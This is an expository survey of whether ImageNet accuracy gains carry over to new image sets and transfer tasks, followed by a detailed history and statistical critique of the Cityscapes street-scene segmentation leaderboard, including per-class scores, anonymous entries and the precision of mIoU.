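Most people who download an ImageNet model want it to recognise the same kinds of object in their own pictures, or want to adapt it to another task, such as diagnosing a disease from a scan or labelling a street scene. A gain on ImageNet may help with one of these uses and not the other, and researchers have tested them separately.

### Objects photographed at home

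ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original ImageNet photographs, but in 2019 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* to differ from them. ImageNet often shows objects upright, from the usual side and in their usual surroundings, so a model can predict "chair" partly from the room around it. For ObjectNet, workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomly varied the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle.

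ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those shared categories, networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, although most of the objects are centered and unobstructed. Barbu and colleagues forbid researchers to tune any model on the images. They also put a one-pixel red border around each image to make stray copies in training sets easier to find.

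One reason for the drop is that ImageNet's pictures are unusually typical of their categories. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the reviewers who looked at each image and tended to keep typical examples. When Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching web captions alone, models trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version.

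Clutter may also contribute to the drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ObjectNet's pictures often contain several objects, so a model may be marked wrong for naming an object other than the labelled one. Clutter and bad labels probably don't explain the whole drop, though. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report that Ali Borji found a substantial part of it remained after allowing for doubtful labels.

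Backgrounds still cause trouble for newer models. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) covers 40 classifiers with ImageNet scores from 63.1% to 88.9%. It uses half of them to choose difficult combinations of object and background, which are also difficult for the other half.

### Accuracy above the line

On new test sets, the models' ranking changed much less than their scores. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2, video frames and other test sets. They rescaled the accuracies so that a point gained near 100% counted for more than one near 50%. Among models with standard training, the rescaled ImageNet score accounted for 95% of the variation in rescaled ObjectNet scores.

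This close relationship makes it easy to mistake a generally better model for a more robust one. If a new training method adds three points on ImageNet, it will probably add some on ObjectNet as well, even if it does nothing in particular for odd angles and backgrounds. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what the ImageNet score predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

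Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images, and β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same ImageNet score usually reach on the new images.

Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the new images, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with ImageNet scores of 80% and 90% usually get 66% and 78% on the new images, model A scores 9 points higher than expected and model B scores 2 points lower. Model B is still the better choice for a user who only wants the most accurate model.

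A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered inputs. On a test of consistency between video frames, models trained this way scored an average of 6.7 points above what their ImageNet accuracy would predict. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the standard version.

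Most of the robustness methods in the study gave little or no benefit on unaltered photographs. Training on more varied data was the only one that helped on several test sets, and the gains were small. Noisy Student, the record holder of 2019, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score would have lost 8.6. A ResNet-101 also trained on Google's JFT images showed no gain.

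The way researchers choose test images can also distort the relationship between ImageNet scores and scores on other images. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The gains look so large mainly because of how the images were selected.

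In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models across other image tasks and usually found the same pattern. For models trained on satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013, accuracy on other pictures from those years almost perfectly predicted accuracy on pictures from 2016 to 2018. On CIFAR-10, even methods that predate deep learning fell on the same trend line as neural networks.

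The relationship between accuracy on familiar and new images did not hold for slides of breast tissue. Among models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The benchmark score would not have helped a hospital choose among these models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse when the training data combine wrong labels with many irrelevant features. ImageNet has many wrong labels, but they have not reversed the relationship on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2.

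### Why models trained on captions stood out

The largest departure from the line came in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares it with ordinary ImageNet models on seven other test sets, including ObjectNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the usual gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other sets by up to 75%, though the best of them only matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet itself.

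OpenAI's researchers then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output using ImageNet's labels. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate to about three years of progress on the leaderboard, but average accuracy on the other test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which was collected using ImageNet's procedure, and fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

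This is the clearest known case of a large ImageNet gain that did not carry over to other photographs. The researchers could not say what caused it, or whether fine-tuning the whole network would have the same effect. If it does, the gains behind some of the last leaderboard records may not carry over either, because the models that set them, including CoCa, were fine-tuned on ImageNet.

CLIP was trained with text and on much more varied images than earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates the effects of these two differences by training CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, so the variety of the images seems to matter most. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), however,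 argues that captions help too. CLIP's failures fit the image-variety explanation better. It read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier working on the raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no images like these digits.

Part of CLIP's advantage may come from how it is measured. An ordinary model trains on ImageNet's photographs and CLIP does not, so CLIP's ImageNet score may understate how good it is in general. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, corrected for this by predicting accuracy from several test sets that together cover what each model trained on. The extra robustness they measured for CLIP-like models then shrank. For someone choosing a model, CLIP was still a better choice than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score.

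### Starting points for other tasks

A network that is poor at recognising a chair on its side can still have learned a lot about edges, textures and shapes that helps with other tasks. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks with ImageNet scores from 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures.

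They first froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.99, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.96. When they trained the same designs from scratch, without ImageNet's photographs, it fell to 0.55, and to 0.29 for the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 images.

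The 0.99 correlation came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had retrained with identical settings. They found no significant correlation for frozen networks when they used the publicly available versions. They traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label a probability below 100%. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, usually for the better, but they made the frozen features less useful for other tasks, by about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. A laboratory that chose its training procedure by ImageNet score would therefore have published a worse starting point for those tasks. Fine-tuning the networks removed most of this disadvantage.

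Better network designs improved the identification of car and aircraft models, but pre-training on ImageNet's photographs barely helped. Inception v4, a Google network, identified car models correctly 92.7% of the time when trained from scratch and 93.3% after pre-training.

### Datasets collected for practical use

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, many through the same kinds of search used for ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the experiment on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and tuned the settings for each. The table covers the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet and puts every task's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

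| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Naming animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite pictures | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The networks all lie within about 13 points of each other, and such a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker in the correlations. The gains are more informative, and they are close to zero on four of the six tasks.

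A flat line can also mean that a task is already solved. This is probably the case for the satellite pictures, on which most of the networks exceeded 99%. The eye disease task still had room for improvement. Stronger random changes to the colour and geometry of the training images added three points on their own, and the winners of a Kaggle contest on the same task did better than any single network Fang and colleagues submitted. Better methods existed, but researchers were not finding them by pursuing higher ImageNet scores.

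Fang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet accuracy predicts success on web images and little else. They reproduced Kornblith's strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with their own set-up, so the difference between the two studies' results seems to come from the datasets. But similarity to ImageNet does not fully explain it. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy brought the largest gains on microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, and barely any on ordinary photographs of cassava leaves. The protein task had more room for improvement, which may matter as much as where the pictures came from.

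### What pre-training adds on Cityscapes

In *In Defense of Pre-trained ImageNet Architectures for Real-time Semantic Segmentation*, Oršić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) measured how much ImageNet pre-training helps with segmenting street scenes. They built a fast segmentation system around ResNet-18 and trained it on Cityscapes twice, once starting from ImageNet parameters and once from random ones. The pre-trained version reached 75.4% mIoU on the validation images. The randomly initialized version reached 70.4%, even though it went through the training images 400 times instead of 200. With MobileNetV2 instead of ResNet-18, the gap was 5.9 points. On CamVid, a street-scene dataset with fewer than 500 training images, the gap was between 7 and 9 points.

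A year earlier, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, found that pre-training on ImageNet made no difference to the final result on COCO, a large dataset for detecting objects in everyday scenes. With the usual length of training, the pre-trained detector reached an average precision of 40.3, compared with 36.8 for a detector that started from random parameters. After three times as much training, the second detector had caught up. He and colleagues then reduced the number of training images.

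| COCO training images | Pre-trained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Cityscapes has 2,975 finely labelled training images, so the two results are compatible. The comparison is rough, because a Cityscapes image has a label for every pixel, while a COCO image has boxes and outlines for a handful of objects. Factors other than the number of images also matter. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 images but few objects in each, training from scratch stayed 5 points behind. Longer training might also have closed some of the gap on Cityscapes, because Oršić and colleagues doubled the length of training, while He and colleagues had needed to triple it.

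Both experiments compare ImageNet pre-training with none, so they don't show whether a network with a higher ImageNet score also works better on street scenes. Oršić and colleagues found that ERFNet, which was designed for segmentation rather than ImageNet, gained only 1.7 points from pre-training. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet's labels scored slightly lower on COCO than those trained from a random start, although they trained about four times faster.

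### ImageNot

Most of these studies reuse models already trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have judged the same designs best if they had spent the decade competing on a different dataset.

The researchers built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but differs in almost every other way. They chose nouns from WordNet that ImageNet does not cover, such as "cleats" and "batter". They then used a language model to compare each noun's dictionary definition with captions in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web images, and kept the images with the closest captions. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart correctly identified the source of 97% of images.

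Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt. They already knew the ImageNet ranking and could have biased the results towards it while tuning, so they fixed the same tuning budget for every design in advance. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. EfficientNet V2 was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, scoring 85% against 57% on ImageNet and about 60% against about 40% on ImageNot.

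This is strong evidence that the large advances of the 2010s did not depend on ImageNet's particular photographs, categories or careful labels. It is weaker evidence about small advances, because the nine designs span 28 points on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs that were popular enough to appear in the main software libraries, and a design that worked only on ImageNet might never have become popular. Each design also kept most of its own training procedure, with 90 passes through the data for AlexNet and 600 for EfficientNet V2, so the ranking compares architectures together with their training procedures.

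ImageNot's noisy labels were good enough for ranking the model designs but less useful for pre-training. Models pre-trained on ImageNot were less accurate on CIFAR-10 than models pre-trained on ImageNet, and the gap was clearest when only the last layer was retrained.

### When rankings carry over

Freiesleben and Zezulka interpret the ImageNet evidence as showing that scores drop sharply but rankings stay stable, which is also Hardt's general view of benchmarks. ObjectNet and ImageNot support this view well. But the models in those comparisons had trained on the same images, and many differed widely in accuracy. CLIP and ResNet-101 tie on ImageNet but differ widely on other datasets because they learned from different data. *LOVM* (2023) similarly found that ImageNet scores did not show how the ranking of models trained on images and text changed from one dataset to the next.

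Closely matched models also change rank when they share the same training data. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) fine-tunes networks on a few examples per category from each of ten datasets. All three networks in the table were pre-trained on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. MAE is a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and Swin-B is another type of transformer.

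| Network | Average of ten datasets | Fungi | Plant disease | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.9% | 47.6% | 72.5% | 51.7% |
| MAE | 77.4% | 62.1% | 85.9% | 52.3% |
| Swin-B | 77.6% | 60.7% | 86.1% | 55.4% |

ResNet-50 comes last on all ten datasets. MAE and Swin-B each beat the other on five, mostly by margins that chance could explain. MAE leads ResNet-50 by more than 14 points on fungi but by less than one on aircraft.

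Results agree even less on medical images. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested two large pre-trained models on five prostate-scan tasks and found that they improved most where their pre-training resembled the task. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) compared 23 models on 14 tasks with three-dimensional scans, and no pre-trained model was in the top three on every task. It also tried to predict the best models from quick measurements, so that hospitals and laboratories would not have to fine-tune every one. Its shortlists of three did not include the best model for tasks that required a diagnosis or a number for the whole scan.

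## The Cityscapes leaderboard from 2016 onwards

Cityscapes scores are harder to interpret than ImageNet scores. The test set has 1,525 images instead of 100,000, and the headline score gives a rare class such as "train" the same weight as "road". But the organisers publish each entry's score on every class, so readers can see which objects the gains came from.

### Recording and labelling the streets

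Researchers at the carmaker Daimler and three German research institutions built Cityscapes for work on self-driving cars. Over several months in spring, summer and autumn, they drove a car with a stereo camera behind the windscreen through 50 cities, mostly in Germany but also in neighbouring countries. According to the Cityscapes website, the footage shows daytime scenes in good or medium weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not film in heavy rain or snow because they thought those conditions required special methods and datasets.

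The team picked 5,000 of several hundred thousand frames by hand for fine labelling, all from 27 of the 50 cities. In the other 23 cities, they took a frame every 20 seconds or 20 metres, which gave 20,000 images for coarse labelling. Annotators spent less than seven minutes on each coarse image, drawing rough polygons inside objects and leaving many edges unlabelled. The finely labelled images make up the training, validation and test sets, while the coarse ones are only extra training data.

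The annotators used 30 classes, of which 19 count towards the score. The organisers left out classes that were too rare and treated objects such as caravans and tunnels as void. By convention, foreground objects have no holes, so sky between leaves counts as tree, and a street seen through a car's windows counts as car. A system that correctly labelled those patches as sky or street would lose points.

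To check quality, the team had different annotators label the same 30 images. They agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% after excluding those that either annotator had marked as void.

### Why it replaced CamVid and KITTI

Earlier street-scene datasets were small and local. CamVid has about 700 labelled frames from ten minutes of video shot in Cambridge. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, had no official pixel labels, though several research groups had separately labelled about 700 of its frames. The fine labels in Cityscapes cover about 15 times as many pixels as CamVid's. Cityscapes streets are also busier, with an average of 7 people and 12 vehicles per image, compared with 0.8 and 4 in KITTI.

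Cordts and colleagues also showed that a model trained on Cityscapes could do well on older datasets. They trained FCN-8s on half-resolution Cityscapes images and ran it on those datasets without adaptation. On CamVid, it correctly labelled an average of 72.6% of each class's pixels, compared with 62.9% for the best published method. It also beat the best result on one set of KITTI labels, by 70.9% to 61.6%, and came within a percentage point of the best result on another. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) calls Cityscapes the most widely used benchmark for urban driving scenes.

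Cordts and colleagues also argued that general image benchmarks ranked methods differently from Cityscapes. They invited groups with leading methods to tune their methods for Cityscapes, then compared the results with those on PASCAL VOC. A method from Adelaide ranked first on PASCAL VOC and second on Cityscapes. DPN fell from second to sixth, and FCN-8s rose from last to third. They concluded that generic datasets might not be enough for serious progress on street scenes.

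The benchmark's own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the disagreement with PASCAL VOC came from image size. Cityscapes images have two megapixels, which was too much for many graphics cards of the time, so several groups shrank them. Entries that shrank the images less always ranked higher. FCN-8s scored 65.3% on full-size images but only 61.9% at half size, below all three half-size entries from other groups. DPN scored 59.1% on images shrunk by a factor of three. The results table on the Cityscapes website also lists a later version of DPN, trained on full-size images and without the coarse labels, at 66.8%. That would have put it second in the original comparison, just ahead of Adelaide's 66.4%. Unlike PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes did reward finding small, distant objects in large images, as a car's software must, but it had not shown that methods that were better on ordinary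 photographs were worse on streets.

### From 65% to 87%

Cordts (2016) announced the first results on 1 March 2016 and opened the evaluation server on 27 March. The table shows scores from then on, taken from the official Cityscapes results as of November 2024. Years are publication years, except for the last two entries, where they are estimates based on position in the list.

| Year | Entry | Test mIoU | Main feature |
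|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FCN-8s | 65.3% | ImageNet classifier adapted to label pixels |
| 2016 | Dilation10 | 67.1% | Filters with gaps, which cover a wider area |
| 2016 | DeepLabv2 | 70.4% | Similar filters in a 101-layer ResNet |
| 2016 | PSPNet, first version | 80.2% | Combines local detail with summaries of larger regions |
| 2017 | PSPNet, second version | 81.2% | Also trained on the validation images |
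| 2018 | Mapillary | 82.0% | Saves memory during training |
| 2020 | Naive-Student | 85.2% | Learns from its own labels for video frames |
| 2020 | Hierarchical Multi-Scale Attention | 85.4% | Learns which image size to trust for each region |
| 2021 | InverseForm | 85.8% | Training penalty for misplaced boundaries |
| 2022 | MeiTuan-BaseModel | 86.5% | Not disclosed |
| 2023 | GEELY-ATC-SEG | 86.7% | Not disclosed |

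Most of the progress came in the first year. *DeepLab* (2016) reports that one group's first network took third place before the public release, with 63.1%, or 64.8% with the coarse labels. A few months later, the group's new ResNet-based version reached 70.4%. In February 2017, the University of Adelaide congratulated Zifeng Wu and Chunhua Shen on topping the "hotly contested" leaderboard again (*Number 1 in Semantic Segmentation*, 2017). Their best entry, ResNet-38, is listed in the table at 80.6%, 13.5 points above the best of the first results.

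Progress then slowed. The record rose by about five points between early 2017 and 2020, and by 1.3 points between 2020 and the GEELY-ATC-SEG entry. By November 2024, at least 22 entries had scored between 85% and 86.7%.

### Which classes improved

The next table breaks the score down by class for two early systems and the two highest entries. It lists the classes in order of the gain from FCN-8s to MeiTuan-BaseModel.

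| Class | FCN-8s | PSPNet (second version) | MeiTuan-BaseModel | GEELY-ATC-SEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 35.3 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| Bus | 48.6 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Train | 46.5 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Wall | 34.9 | 58.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Rider | 51.4 | 71.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Pole | 47.4 | 67.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Fence | 44.2 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Motorcycle | 51.6 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
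| Traffic light | 60.1 | 76.1 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| Traffic sign | 65.0 | 80.5 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| Bicycle | 66.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| Person | 77.1 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Sidewalk | 78.4 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| Terrain | 69.3 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Building | 89.2 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| Car | 92.6 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Vegetation | 91.4 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Sky | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
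| Road | 97.4 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| **Mean** | **65.3** | **81.2** | **86.5** | **86.7** |

The mean rose by 21.2 points from FCN-8s to MeiTuan-BaseModel. Four of the 19 classes (truck, bus, train and wall) account for about 9.5 of those points. Road rose by only 1.6 points, but that was more than half of the 2.6 points it had left to gain.

Much of the early gain on vehicles probably came from telling types of vehicle apart. Cordts and colleagues gave FCN-8s the exact outline of every region in the test images, so it had to choose only the class. It scored 79.4%, which means it lost more than 20 points through wrong classes alone. If the 19 classes are merged into seven broader categories, such as "vehicle", its ordinary score rises from 65.3% to 85.7%, though merging also hides errors on small classes. A badly labelled wall matters little once walls and buildings share a category. Labelling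 a truck as a bus lowers the score for both classes, because the pixels count as missed for "truck" and false for "bus". For a car that has to brake, mistaking a truck for a bus is usually less serious than missing a pedestrian, yet fixing the first error can raise mIoU more.

Since PSPNet, the gains have shifted towards walls, poles, riders, fences and trains, while terrain (ground such as grass or soil) has barely improved. Terrain gained 6.3 points in all, closing only a fifth of its shortfall. The border between a rough lawn and the vegetation beside it may be partly a matter of judgement. Cordts and colleagues measured agreement between annotators over all pixels together, not for each class, so it is hard to know whether the systems or the labels are limiting the terrain score.

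The top entry, GEELY-ATC-SEG, leads the runner-up, MeiTuan-BaseModel, by 0.2 points overall, and about two thirds of that lead comes from the truck class. GEELY-ATC-SEG scores higher on six classes, ties on two and scores lower on eleven. A developer who cared most about people, riders and traffic lights would prefer MeiTuan-BaseModel, if the differences are real.

### Gains without a new architecture

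As on ImageNet, researchers raised their scores considerably without changing the network. The official results list several entries in two or more versions, some of which differ in only one respect.

| System | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | Training objective matched to IoU | 58.3% | 63.1% |
| LRR-4x | Coarse labels | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-38 | Coarse labels and multi-scale testing | 78.4% | 80.6% |
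| tek-Ifly | Three networks combined instead of one | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| PSPNet | Training on the validation images as well | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| DCNAS | Images from Mapillary Vistas | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| SWideRNet | Images from Mapillary Vistas | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| SWideRNet | Predicted labels for further images | 84.1% | 85.1% |

ENet is a small, fast network whose developers trained it in the usual way, by rewarding it for each correct pixel. Another group trained it further with the Lovász-Softmax loss, which approximates IoU and can be used in training. The network ran as fast as before and scored 4.8 points higher, with IoU rising on 18 of the 19 classes. Training for the benchmark's own measure also helped the network find more of the small objects, and IoU on traffic lights went from 34.1% to 52.0%.

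The coarse labels helped mainly with rare, large objects. They were the only change to LRR-4x, and truck, bus and train supplied about two thirds of its gain. The same three classes account for nearly two thirds of ResNet-38's gain, but its developers added multi-scale testing at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. ResNet-38's result on the website's second score, which gives small and large objects equal weight, fell from 59.1% to 57.8%.

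In multi-scale testing, a system processes enlarged and reduced copies of each image, often with mirror images as well, and combines the predictions. One entry in the official results used six sizes and mirrored each one, for twelve passes per image. Mapillary's *New Benchmarks for Semantic Segmentation Models* (2018) reports that the company's network scored 53.37% in a single pass on Mapillary Vistas, its own street-scene dataset, while the winner of a 2017 contest had needed 24 passes per image to reach 52.99%.

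Mapillary Vistas has five times as many images as Cityscapes, from all over the world, and 65 classes. SWideRNet's developers submitted it with three sets of training data, so its results show most clearly what such data adds. With only the fine Cityscapes labels it scored 80.4%, less than PSPNet had reached years earlier with the coarse labels. Adding Vistas images raised the score by 3.7 points. The developers then used a trained network to label more Cityscapes images, including video frames, and training on those labels added another point. The wall, truck, bus and train classes accounted for three quarters of the total gain. They have few examples among the 2,975 training images, so a network can improve on them simply by training on more examples.

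Tuning also raised scores. NVIDIA's *Accelerating Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a team that reached the top of the leaderboard with 83.2%, using a network derived from DeepLabV3+. The team varied the training images aggressively, gave some classes more weight and sampled all classes evenly. It searched for good settings on a cluster of 5,280 graphics processors, which few university groups could match.

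These gains make it hard to tell how much architectures have improved since 2017. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between ResNet-38 and kMaX-DeepLab, a 2022 Google design that used only the fine Cityscapes labels after pre-training on ImageNet and made a single pass over each image. kMaX-DeepLab scored 83.2%, almost five points more than the version of ResNet-38 that also used only fine labels and a single image size. So newer networks are better, though kMaX-DeepLab's larger pre-training set may explain part of the difference. kMaX-DeepLab's score is 3.5 points below the leaderboard's best, a gap about as large as SWideRNet's gain from Vistas.

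The ImageNet contest ranked entries that used outside data separately. The Cityscapes leaderboard marks whether an entry used coarse labels, depth or video, but has no column for other datasets. SWideRNet's version trained with Vistas images therefore has the same marks as the version trained without them, and readers can tell them apart only because the developers put Vistas in the name. The marks also depend on what teams report, and one early entry carries a correction saying it had used the coarse labels.

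### Anonymous entries

In November 2024, nine entries had scores of 86.1% or more. Seven were anonymous, including the top two. Five of the seven had no description, and the other two were described as "Using advanced AI techniques" and "AntGroup AI vision algo". The two entries that weren't anonymous were VLTSeg, at 86.4%, and InternImage, at 86.1%. Only InternImage was marked as having public code.

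Anonymous submission is useful because many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a public leaderboard would reveal them. WildDash, a similar benchmark for driving scenes, lets teams withhold their names for this reason and add them later. PSPNet first appeared on the Cityscapes list as "SenseSeg_1026" and received its proper name and a reference to the paper afterwards. The leading anonymous entries never added these details, although several had been listed for two years or more, much longer than a review normally takes. Their names suggest companies such as Meituan, Geely and Ant Group, which may have wanted the ranking without disclosing the method.

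The best entry with a paper is only 0.3 points behind the leader, so the loss in accuracy is small compared with the loss of information. Nobody outside Geely can tell whether 86.7% came from a better network, more street images or the combined output of several networks, each of which can add a point or more, as the earlier examples show. Other researchers can't build on the method, run it on new photographs or check whether it would still lead with the same training data as its rivals. If they leave anonymous entries out of their own papers, they may call a method the state of the art when it isn't, but including them means comparing their method with something they know nothing about.

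Anonymity also makes independent results hard to count. Two entries at 85.3%, one named after Jiangsu University, have identical scores on 18 of the 19 classes and differ by 0.1 points on the other. They are almost certainly versions of one system. A cluster of 22 entries may therefore represent rather fewer methods, and their similar scores are weaker evidence of a common limit than they appear to be.

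### How precise is a mean over 19 classes?

Two other anonymous entries, Seg_UJS and ddl_seg, score within 0.2 points of each other on every class except train, where one scores 86.4% and the other 91.9%. That difference moves the mean by 0.29 points, which is nearly all of the gap between their means of 84.3% and 84.6%, and more than the gap between the two leaders.

Cityscapes scores are less precise than the number of test pixels suggests. A network tends to get a whole train right or wrong, so the train's thousands of pixels are closer to one observation than to thousands of independent ones. Suppose the test images contained 50 trains of equal size and a system labelled all of them perfectly. If it then mistook one for a bus, its IoU for trains would fall by two points and its mIoU by about 0.1, not counting the drop in its IoU for buses.

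If errors in the different classes were independent, the standard error of the mean would be

SE(mIoU) ≈ (1/19) × √( Σ SE(IoU_c)² )

where SE(IoU_c) is the standard error for class c. To take invented figures, let it be 3 points for five rare classes and half a point for the other fourteen. The mean then has a standard error of 0.37 points, and the five rare classes contribute 93% of its variance. More images of roads would hardly help. Comparing two systems on the same images is more precise than this, because both meet the same difficult trains. The ImageNet organisers measured such uncertainty by resampling their test images, but the Cityscapes tables give no error margins.

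Training the same network again also changes its score. *Mask DINO* (2022) lists a mean score of 78.7% and a highest score of 79.0% for Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation system, on the Cityscapes validation images. The published figure was 79.4%. The 0.7-point gap between the mean and the published figure is slightly larger than the gap between the first and ninth entries on the leaderboard, which scored 86.7% and 86.1%. Scores may vary less for stronger systems and on the test set, which is three times as large as the validation set, but the order of the top nine entries is probably not reliable.

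If the leaders are tied, Cityscapes meets the first condition for saturation as Akhtar and colleagues define it. The second, that scores are close to the highest attainable, is harder to judge. Cordts and colleagues provide some evidence. They shrank the reference labels, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it were a system's prediction. Labels shrunk by a factor of 8 scored 90.7%, and those shrunk by a factor of 16 scored 84.6%. A system could therefore classify every region correctly and still lose more than nine points by drawing edges too coarsely. Some of the leading systems' remaining errors must lie along such edges, where careful annotators also differ by a few pixels. But 74% on walls and fences leaves room for ordinary mistakes as well, so "stagnant" is the safer description until someone measures a second human annotator's mIoU.

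### Use of the benchmark since then

The organisers added tasks as scores on the first one levelled off. In 2019 they introduced panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual cars and people, and in 2020 they added 3D vehicle detection. The evaluation server still accepts entries for all tasks.

Researchers still use the original task, but often to compare components instead of competing for the record. *A3-FPN* (2026) tests a new way of combining features from different scales and reports up to 81.54%, well below the leaders, because it compares networks of modest size. *DINOv3* (2025) makes its main comparison of segmentation systems on ADE20k, a dataset of more varied scenes, where its score of 63.0% equals the previous best.

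*A3-FPN* reports its results on the public validation images, as many ImageNet papers do, and such scores can be too favourable. InternImage scored 87.0% on the validation images and 86.1% on the test set, a drop larger than the spread among the nine leading entries. The drop may come partly from harder test images and partly from choosing settings on the validation set. *Semantic Prism* (2026) also uses the validation images but avoids the second problem by choosing its main training settings without them. It also reports a separate mIoU for thin and rare classes, which makes it easier to see whether a higher mean came from poles or from a few trains.

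## How Cityscapes-trained models perform outside the benchmark's conditions

The leading Cityscapes entries have mIoU scores too close to rank them reliably, but the models may differ in ways that mIoU does not measure. The score counts pixels, so a distant pedestrian barely affects it. The test images were taken only in daylight and fair weather, mostly in Germany. A developer of driving systems would want to know whether a higher score also means better results on small objects, at night and in other countries.

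### Counting road users instead of pixels

The second score that the Cityscapes organisers publish, the instance-level IoU (iIoU), covers eight classes of people and vehicles. Cityscapes defines it as

iIoU = iTP / (iTP + FP + iFN)

The organisers compute iTP and iFN by multiplying each pixel of a real object by the average object size in its class divided by the object's own size. Every car then has the same total weight, however few pixels it covers. False positives keep their ordinary weight, because a pixel wrongly labelled "car" doesn't belong to any real car.

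Suppose the test images contain one car of 10,000 pixels and one of 100, and a model finds all of the first and none of the second. Its IoU is 10,000/10,100, or 99%. The iIoU gives each car the same total weight, equal to the average car size of 5,050 pixels, so the model's iIoU is 50%.

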